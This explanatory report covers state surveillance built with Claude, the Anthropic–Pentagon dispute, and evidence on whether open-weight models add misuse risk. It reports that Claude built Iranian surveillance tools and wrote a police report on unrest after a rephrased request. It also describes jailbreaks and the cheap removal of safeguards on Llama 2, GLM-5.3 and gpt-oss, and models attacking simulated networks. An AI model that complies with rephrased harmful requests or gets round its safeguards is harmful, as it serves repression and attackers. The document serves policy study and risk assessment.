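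| Two Iranian security units | Tools that reveal who is behind an account, and analysis of posts | 39 opposition and diaspora accounts picked out |
| A commercial vendor, probably S2T | Sorting social media users by place, social group and politics | A pilot |

In Mali and Iran, Claude mainly did engineering work. One person with a Claude subscription built a system that can collect calls and texts on all three of Mali's mobile networks, recognise a speaker's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption and compile a file on any phone number. In the Chinese cases, Claude mostly did analysis and translation. The contractor interested in Syria spoke no Arabic, but used Claude to write to possible recruits in the local dialect and to translate their replies as they came in.

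Claude's safeguards were uneven. Claude refused to help with covert interrogation and turned down the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but it built many of their surveillance tools. This is hard to prevent because code that collects social media posts looks much the same whether a marketing firm or a secret police force ordered it. In one of the Chinese police cases, Claude refused to write a report on unrest, then complied when the user rephrased the request.

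Some of the cases are less dramatic than they sound. Anthropic's introduction describes a Chinese unit that once employed many teams of analysts and has shrunk to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. The detailed account of what seems to be the same case, a religious affairs desk, doesn't give the number of investigations or analysts. Another Chinese operation scored 15 to 30 or more news articles a day by political sensitivity, which one clerk could do by hand. These cases are better evidence that AI has become part of the office routine than that it has vastly increased surveillance.

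The cases also include little information about what happened to the people under surveillance. Human rights groups have documented abductions by Mali's security services, but Anthropic doesn't link any of them to the platform. A company can see only what people do with its own models. Agencies that use Chinese or locally run models wouldn't appear in its cases, so the cases aren't evidence of how common the practice is.

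### The chance that democracies turn authoritarian

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the political risk in a survey in May and June 2026. Of the ten largest economies, China and Russia count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, while the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada do not. The median expert expected the number of authoritarian countries in this group to stay about the same until 2040. But if AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight turn authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least three do.

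If the eight democracies had equal and independent chances of turning authoritarian, each would need about a 12% chance to produce the 25%. The same assumption gives about a 6% chance that three or more would do so, close to the panel's answer. But the risks differ by country, and one democracy's collapse could make another's more likely.

That is a high number for such an extreme outcome. "Authoritarian" is the lowest of the index's four categories, and in the 2024 edition even Turkey was one category above it. A country could lose much of its press freedom and judicial independence and still not count as authoritarian.

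The forecast doesn't show how much of the danger comes from surveillance, or even from AI. Experts who gave high numbers mentioned surveillance, censorship and repression, but AI that advanced this fast could also upset politics by putting millions of people out of work. The comparison with the expected outcome can also mislead, because an expert could expect two authoritarian countries without rapid progress and still give a 20% chance of four, in which case AI would add only five percentage points.

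### Reasons to doubt that AI changes much

Sceptics argue that repression depends more on political will and institutions than on technology. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, partly supports them. He told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but does not fundamentally change whom governments target (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026). Nearly all the governments in Anthropic's cases were watching the same dissidents and minorities as before. A country with independent courts and a free press could have the same software without using it against such groups.

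But AI can also weaken the institutions that are supposed to restrain its use. Malian law requires a court order for some surveillance records, but the consultant designed the platform to get round that requirement. The part that writes files on people doesn't check for an order unless someone turns that check on. Large surveillance programmes have also needed many employees, any of whom might refuse an order or talk to a journalist. If AI lets an agency operate with fewer staff, fewer people will be in a position to do either. An OpenAI researcher noted in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) that the public might never have heard about the National Security Agency's excesses without Edward Snowden.

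Another objection is that older tools are already enough for surveillance. The US Army managed its Vietnam-era files without AI, and China's facial-recognition systems came before modern chatbots. This argument is strong for well-funded states with a short list of enemies, because AI would mainly make their work faster. It is weaker for poor states, and for watching people who aren't on anyone's list yet. Keyword filters were coarse and easy to get round, as Schneier noted of Chinese censorship, but a language model can often recognise a complaint that avoids the banned words.

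Mistakes are a more practical limit on AI surveillance. Suppose a model searches a population of 25 million for 2,500 protest organisers and judges 99% of people correctly. It finds 2,475 of the organisers but also wrongly flags about 250,000 other people, so only about one in a hundred of those flagged is an organiser. Spending an hour checking each name would occupy about 126 officials for a year.

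An intelligence service could have the resources to do that checking, or it could skip it. Just Security warns that analysts tend to trust a computer's output, and may fear blame for ignoring a correct warning more than for acting on a false one. Errors make surveillance less useful for catching particular people but no less frightening, so a government that wants people to stay at home may not mind much if it sometimes questions the wrong person.

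### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The legal question became a public dispute in the United States in early 2026. Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In January, the department asked for "unrestricted use" for all lawful purposes, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits.

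The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans (which is illegal)" (San Mateo Daily Journal, *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways*). Its technology chief, Emil Michael, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the country already had "a robust set of laws about surveillance" that had gone through the democratic process. Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, said that the president and the department have authority over the military, not a technology company.

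Amodei replied in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He accepted that the department makes military decisions and supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. But he argued that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law hasn't kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can now assemble them into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". He also wrote that the department had threatened both to label Anthropic a security risk and to force it to remove the limits. He called these threats contradictory because the second implies that Claude is essential.

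Parnell and Amodei may both be right about the law, because they seem to mean different things by "mass surveillance". The phrase has no fixed meaning in American law, as Lawfare points out. Intercepting Americans' communications in bulk without individual warrants would be plainly illegal, but filming traffic from aircraft would not. The Pentagon doesn't count the data it buys as mass domestic surveillance, so its promise to obey the law doesn't rule out buying data, the practice that worried Amodei most.

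OpenAI made its own deal with the department. At first, the deal did not explicitly rule out the use of purchased data, according to Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026). The OpenAI researcher who mentioned Snowden wrote soon afterwards that the two sides now explicitly understood the deal to rule out such use. By May, eight companies had agreed to supply AI for "lawful operational use" on the Pentagon's classified networks.

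The department carried out its threat to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. It cancelled its contracts with the company and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a federal judge in California called the label "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

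On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department in the other case, which concerned a different law. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority found that the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for regulating AI. The majority also noted that Claude's restrictions had stopped government users' work more than once. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

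Both cases are about how the government may treat a supplier, so neither will decide whether the government may use AI to analyse the data it buys. Matthew Guariglia, an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supports Anthropic in court, argued in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that privacy should rest on laws passed by Congress rather than on a company's terms. The government makes a similar argument about who should decide, but Guariglia thinks the existing laws are too weak. A win for Anthropic would not change those laws, and the Pentagon would still have eight other suppliers.

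## What would show that an open model is more dangerous than a closed one?

An AI company that publishes its model's weights can no longer turn away a government or ban a suspected terrorist. This loss of control makes the model more dangerous only if the company would have used its control to prevent some harm. The comparison therefore depends on the marginal risk, which is the danger that the release itself adds.

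Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made the first full case for judging open models this way in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Many of the paper's 25 authors were academics, but a few worked for companies that release or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

They start from five properties that set open models apart. More people can get them, and users can change them more deeply. Users can also run them on their own computers, so a hospital doesn't have to send patients' records to an AI company. The developer cannot take the model back, or see or moderate what people do with it. Both the benefits and the risks come from these properties. A restrictive licence does little to limit access. In March 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, but the weights quickly leaked.

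### Six steps, applied to biological weapons

Kapoor and colleagues argue that any analysis of misuse should go through six steps. This table applies them to biological weapons, using evidence that mostly appeared later:

| Step | Biological weapons |
|---|---|
| Name the threat and the attacker | One to five people without state backing who want to cause an epidemic. A state laboratory would need a separate analysis. |
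| Estimate the risk without open models | The nearest figure is Righetti's estimate of 0.15% a year, for a world in which AI can't yet coach novices. |
| List the existing defences | Checks on DNA orders, which many suppliers make voluntarily; police work; vaccines and immunity |
| Find evidence of what open models add | Compare people who use an open model with people who use the internet or a closed model. |
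| Judge how easily society could defend itself against the added risk | Compulsory checks on DNA orders would help whichever model an attacker used. |
| State the uncertainties and assumptions | How many people would try, how much hands-on skill AI can teach, and how fast models will improve |

The fourth step is the hardest, partly because the answer depends on the comparison. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of the people who attempt a dangerous laboratory task succeed with a new open model:

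| What they would have used otherwise | Success rate with it | What the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| The internet alone | 2% | 3 percentage points |
| A closed model with working safeguards | 2.5% | 2.5 points |
| An older open model | 4% | 1 point |
| A closed model whose safeguards they get round | 5% | Nothing |

Depending on the comparison, a critic could correctly say that the new model makes success two and a half times as likely, and a defender could correctly say that it adds nothing. For a decision about release, the best comparison is with whatever attackers would use if the developer kept the weights private. In early 2023 that was mostly the internet, but today it may well be an older open model. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that closed models are safe, because users can often get round the safeguards.

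### What the earlier studies lacked

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against the six steps. Only the study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material covered all six. A study of disinformation, for instance, showed that AI makes propaganda cheaper to write, but not whether the propaganda persuades anyone. It also left out the cost of spreading the propaganda through fake accounts, which probably exceeds the cost of writing it.

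They then tried the method on two threats themselves. They judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI too. But they found a considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people. Open image models had made these much easier to produce, many of the models ran on an ordinary laptop, and the images had already harmed people.

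Their finding on software flaws now looks dated. It depended on the assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. But Xinhua reported that in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their models had broken into other companies' systems.

For most of the threats, including biological weapons, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to show how much risk open models add. This doesn't mean that open models are safe, though people sometimes cite it that way, because an incomplete study may still be right about the danger. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method covers only risks that someone has already thought of, and that it doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits.

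### A test case from 2023

The biological study on their list was *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). The team, which included Kevin Esvelt, gave 17 people one to three hours to find out how someone might obtain a historical pandemic virus. The participants ranged from non-experts to biology graduate students.

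Participants put their questions to the original Llama 2, Meta's largest open model at the time, and to a version that outside developers had retrained to answer anything. The retraining cost about $200, compared with roughly $5 million to train the original. The organisers told participants to say openly that they were planning an attack. The original almost always refused, while the altered version nearly always tried to help, and all but one participant found the altered version much more helpful. Nobody found all the information on the organisers' private checklist, though one person came close.

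This study is good evidence that people can strip the safeguards from an open model quickly and cheaply, but poor evidence of how much the model helped them. Every participant used both versions and could also search the web. Because no group had the internet alone, we can't tell whether 17 people with a search engine would have got just as far. Kapoor and colleagues gave the study full marks for only one of the six steps, naming the threat, and partial marks for another, existing defences.

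Two other features of the design may make the altered version look more important than it is. First, Gopal and colleagues wanted participants to state their harmful intent openly, because the original was standing in for a future model with near-perfect safeguards. A real attacker would lie, and one participant did get the original to cooperate by using a cover story. Second, the researchers checked whether the altered version could supply what participants had missed, and found that it could if someone asked the right question. But part of the difficulty for a novice is knowing what to ask.

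Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that all this information was already public. They replied that AI saves people the work of finding and understanding it, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". This is a reasonable hypothesis. Later uplift trials tested whether AI makes people more capable by including a group with only internet access, which the Gopal study lacked.

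Even those trials don't isolate the effect of releasing weights. Researchers would need to give the same harmless task to three groups: one with the internet alone, one with a closed model as the company sells it, and one with an equally capable model without safeguards. Participants would have to be free to lie to the closed model. The difference between the second and third groups' results would show how much protection the safeguards provide, which is what an open release gives up. The Active Site trial compared the internet with models that ran without safety classifiers, so it included rough versions of the first and third groups but not the second.

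### Objections to marginal risk as a standard

Some critics think marginal risk is the wrong test even when researchers measure it well, partly because nobody can undo a release. CFG's *Beyond the binary* describes open models as having "no undo button". If a company discovers after a year that its closed model is helping attackers, it can fix or withdraw the model, but an open one stays available. How much this matters depends on what other developers do. If someone else would have released an equally capable open model six months later, the release brings the danger forward by six months. The objection is therefore strongest for the first open model to reach a new level of ability and much weaker for later ones.

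Critics also point out that a result for a current model may not hold for future ones. Gopal and colleagues were mainly worried about future models and used Llama 2 as a stand-in. Even the same weights can become more dangerous after release, as people retrain them or connect them to better tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), from Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, supports comparing open models with existing ones. But it says that a comparison on the day of release doesn't establish how much harm will follow, and that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison.

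The most serious objection concerns the baseline. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. With a post-AI baseline, each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose a rule permits any release that adds no more than 10% to the existing risk. Ten releases that each add the full 10% would multiply the risk by about 2.6, though no single increase would look large. Righetti's 0.15% a year would become 0.39% after ten such releases and 1% after twenty.

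Developers could also game such a rule. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* points out that a company can always make a large increase in risk look acceptable by splitting it into smaller steps. Under the 10% rule, a company could reach a forbidden 46% increase through four permitted releases. If ten companies each add 1% a month, the total risk grows by about 10% a month and more than triples within a year.

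*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparing an open release with the previous one, calling this a "slippery slope". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts the practice with that of older safety-critical industries, which mostly set a limit on acceptable risk in advance and check each system against it.

An open release can also weaken the safeguards on closed models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to competitors' models when judging their own. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promised to remain more protective than that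 developer. Williams and colleagues remark that a regulator would be unlikely to let an airline lower its standards because a rival had killed more passengers.

### How defenders reply

The simplest reply is to keep the baseline fixed. If every developer compared its model with the technology of 2023, the ten releases would clearly show up as a 159% increase. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this, since they suggest comparing open models with older technology such as web search as well as with closed models. The rising baseline is therefore a problem for one way of using marginal risk, not for the idea itself. Williams and colleagues, who criticise comparisons with competitors, still call marginal risk a sensible approach in general.

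They also explain why developers don't just measure total risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating their probability. Setting a limit on total risk would also require estimating how many people would attempt an attack. Comparing two groups in a trial is much easier.

A fixed baseline could also hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. And if an equally capable open model is already available, withholding another may protect nobody. Williams and colleagues doubt this, because an attacker might not know about the other model, might find it hard to switch, or might gain from using both. The first two reasons seem weak for an attacker who plans over many months and can look up which open models are best. The third is stronger, because different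 models are good at different things.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that small increases in risk can add up unnoticed, but says better defences can keep marginal risk low as models improve. For example, effective DNA screening could more than offset a 2.6-fold increase in risk from AI.

These replies don't settle who bears the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues want critics to show that open release adds danger, whereas CFG wants developers to show that it is safe enough. Concordia AI and Z.AI suggest a workable compromise in which open models that surpass the best closed ones would get the most testing before release. A model that only matches existing open models would then need less scrutiny.

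Gopal and colleagues would leave much of the decision to insurers. A developer that released a model's weights would be liable if the model contributed to a catastrophe above a set size, no matter who caused it, and would have to buy insurance. A model with no biological ability would be cheap to insure, while a dangerous one would be expensive. Kapoor and colleagues reply that there is no evidence this would work, and that open developers can hardly take responsibility for uses they can't see.

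### What openness is good for

Kapoor and colleagues claim that open models have several benefits. Outside researchers, auditors and journalists can examine an open model without relying on the developer's account. Scientists can repeat an experiment on an open model years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. In one well-known case, researchers used open models to find strings of text that defeat safeguards. The same strings worked on closed models, so the developers of those models could learn about the weakness too.

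Open models also let small companies build products without spending millions on training. They spread power more widely, because users can change what the model may say instead of having to accept its developer's view, as they must with a closed model. Open models may also reduce the danger that many products built on a single model all fail in the same way, because users can adapt them to behave differently from one another.

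These benefits have limits. To trace where a model's biases came from, researchers need to know what data the developer used, which they can't learn from the weights alone. Open models also do little to reduce concentration in the markets for chips and computing power. Kapoor and colleagues say the size of the economic benefits is largely undocumented, and CFG found few studies of it. As indirect evidence, CFG mentions that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, hosted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as in 2023.

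Defenders of open models who demand strong evidence of the risks should demand strong evidence of the benefits too, and both should be judged against the models people can already download. A new open model that is no better than these adds little danger, but it probably also adds little to science or competition. Releases are difficult to judge when the model is well ahead of every earlier open model, because both the benefits and the risks are largest then.

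### From monitoring to exemption in the United States

In October 2023, President Biden ordered a study of open models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, conducted the study and received 332 public comments. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024), adopted marginal risk as its standard, partly to avoid rules that would treat open models more harshly than other systems with similar risks.

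NTIA considered restricting open weights, promoting them, or monitoring them while preparing to act, and chose monitoring. It found too little evidence to say either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence about risks, track how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, and restrict access if the dangers grew. This was close to the position of Kapoor and colleagues, but NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after developers had built or released the dangerous models.

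Two years later, the government's approach to open models was more relaxed. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that gives officials access to certain models in the 30 days before release. In August, the White House showed AI companies a framework for these reviews that exempts open-weight models from American companies. It applies only to closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, according to Xinhua, though open models might face review later if their abilities jump. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that companies submit their models voluntarily and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

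The exemption makes some sense if open models are clearly less capable than closed ones, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the gap in ability has narrowed considerably. It also argues that a test before release is more valuable for an open model, because the developer can't correct a problem afterwards.

By late 2026, much of the American debate was about China. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories as the default source of open models worldwide and proposes legal protection for American developers who release open models of their own. Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that a software trade group urged Congress in December to preserve access to open models, mainly because they lower costs.

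Restrictions would also face legal and practical obstacles. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether American courts would treat weights as protected speech. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can help only at certain points, since developers lose control of weights once they publish them. An American ban on open releases would not stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing its weights. Supporters of a ban would therefore have to show how much it would hinder an attacker who could still download a Chinese model.

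## What do measurements of open models show?

An attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards could download an open model instead. The further open models trail closed ones, the more ability the attacker gives up. In early December 2026, the best open model was about three months behind on a general index, and the latest estimate for cybersecurity was six to seven months. Nobody appears to have published an equally precise figure for biology, where the evidence comes from tests of individual models.

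### How researchers calculate a lag

The three-month figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing AI models over time. Raschka matched each open model with the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as high. On 3 December, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

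The measured lag depends on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind by this method when Moonshot began selling access to it on 23 October, 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so figures from release day make open models look closer than they usually are.

Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so open models may lag further behind the best AI in existence. But the lag behind released models matters more for misuse, because outsiders can't normally use unreleased ones.

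Other groups have used different tests. The research group Epoch AI lists its results in *Open-weight models*, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers Epoch's cybersecurity index. In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, which examines a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

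| Who measured | Test | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 at release, 3 by 3 December |
| Epoch AI | General index | The best since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | General index | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| AISI | Short cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Up to 7 |
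| Barry | Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The estimates in the table are good enough to show that open models lag by well under a year, but not to show in which field the lag is longer. Epoch AI's figures suggest that open models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability, but CAISI found the opposite when it applied one method to one model.

### Why the lags differ

Much of the variation comes from the choice of questions. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks, or standard tests. Open models trailed by roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on private ones, probably because developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train it on the answers.

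CAISI's results fit that pattern. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. Both GPQA Diamond scores are close to the maximum, so that test may also be too easy to separate good models from very good ones.

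Even two indexes from the same organisation can rank the same models differently. Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Claude Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index. On another Artificial Analysis index, it scored 55, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, as Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

CAISI combined many tests using item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's published scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points better would succeed at the same task about 91% of the time. The method lets researchers compare models given different tests, but it reduces each model to a single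 number, which hides its particular strengths.

The lag in months between open and closed models depends on how fast closed models improve, as well as on the gap in ability. If closed models start improving twice as fast, the same gap in ability becomes half as many months. AISI found that the cybersecurity lag had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. Defenders therefore have less time to prepare, but open models haven't necessarily come closer in ability.

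How useful the delay is depends on the threat. A software company can fix a lot of flaws in six months, but that is very little time to pass a law on DNA screening or build a vaccine factory.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

People can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so testing whether an open model refuses dangerous requests shows little about what a determined attacker could do with it. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find this out by acting as attackers.

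In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They made, but did not release, a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused, trained it further in biology and cybersecurity, and compared it with other models.

In biology, the altered model did better than most other open models, usually by a small margin. It did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 on all but one of the company's own tests, and was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four further tests run by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. No model broke into any of the simulated networks without hints.

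OpenAI rates a model's risk in biology as "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss stayed below that level even after the extra training.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI had also placed o3 below "High", and o3 had already outscored most expert virologists on a troubleshooting test. An open model with special training had roughly matched o3 in about four months.

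There is stronger evidence that gpt-oss added little to what attackers could already download. The other open models had no such training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how far gpt-oss was ahead of them. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that larger datasets or better tools might have improved gpt-oss's performance. OpenAI was also judging a model it wanted to release, though SecureBio's involvement makes this less worrying.

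The study's conclusion about cybersecurity is now outdated. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach the "High" level if progress continued, and within a year open models were completing attacks on simulated networks. No one appears to have published an equally thorough worst-case study of the leading open models of late 2026.

### Tests of Chinese models

The strongest open models now come from China, and most public government testing of them concerns cybersecurity. In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly tested an earlier Moonshot model (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

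Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished in six and seven. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, but the leading closed models did so for 20 flaws on average.

The averages may understate the danger, since an attacker who can try again needs only one success. Open models also make repeated attempts cheaper. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro was much less capable. But the simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas on a real network each failed attempt could expose the attacker.

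Mozilla publishes fixes for security flaws in its Firefox browser some time before users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could use these fixes to attack six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai anticipated some of this and delayed publishing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. The planned delay was about two weeks, far shorter than the months by which open models trail closed ones.

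In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic sells a competing closed model, so it has an interest in this result, but CAISI had found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to help build an attack when the task looked like ordinary security research. These results matter most for people who use a model without modifying it, because anyone who removes the safeguards doesn't need to get past them.

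### The newest results in biology

CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. The comparison fairly reflects what users would get, because CAISI tested the American models with all the protections that apply to public users, and GLM-5.2 as it would run on a user's own computer.

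But CAISI graded only whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answers were right. A confident, detailed and wrong answer would count as unsafe, even though it might mislead an attacker.

The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2's ability on biology and cybersecurity tasks was only a few months behind that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks, all of which had both harmful and legitimate uses.

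Neither test involved people, and in the Active Site trial good scores on written tests translated poorly into success in the lab. The new results suggest that a novice can probably get good biological advice from a downloaded model, but they don't show how much more the novice could accomplish with it.

### What two House chairmen want to do about Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two committees in the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. The Record covered it in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairmen found that both start-ups and large companies were adopting the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. They cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples.

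They called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

These concerns are about dependence on China, not misuse by terrorists or criminals. If Airbnb stopped using a Chinese model, an attacker could still download it. More capable American open models would reduce the dependence but not the misuse. They might not increase misuse much either, at least while the best of them trail the Chinese models by about three months.

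Commentary on Chinese models often mixes such concerns. Just Security proposes testing models for backdoors, for loyalty to a foreign adversary, for how easily outsiders can hijack them and for how easily users can bypass their safeguards. Only the last test is about misuse by the user. Just Security also says that no Chinese model would come close to passing. That seems too sweeping, since none of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 worked, although the model resisted newly devised attacks less well than the American models did.

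### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If people can remove a model's refusals, a developer could instead try to keep the model from ever learning dangerous things. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text.

The filter first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. The strictest version dropped all of them, about 8% of the main training text. A milder version used a small AI model to check the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept those that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

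O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did much worse on these questions and no worse on unrelated subjects. Training them on up to 300 million tokens of text about the missing material did not give them the knowledge. Filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, whereas earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred.

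The main weakness is that a filtered model can still use the missing facts if someone supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues showed this by giving the models those facts, as a web search might. Another type of defence helped, but nothing they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents.

The models were also small and not very knowledgeable. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it got half the questions right (random guessing would get a quarter). A much larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the remaining text. The 300 million tokens are only about 1/1,800 of the original training text, so a well-funded attacker could use a good deal more if they could find suitable material.

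OpenAI's experience suggests that removing only some of the biological text from a model's training data has little effect. For gpt-oss, the company roughly halved the text from several biological datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data was not reduced in this way. A model can presumably learn a fact from half as many examples, which would explain why O'Brien and colleagues got better results by removing nearly all of them.

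Filtering also hinders legitimate research, and the developer of an open model can't restore the removed knowledge only for trusted users. A company could release an open model without the knowledge and offer a closed model that provides it to scientists whose identity the company has checked.

### Biological design tools are mostly open

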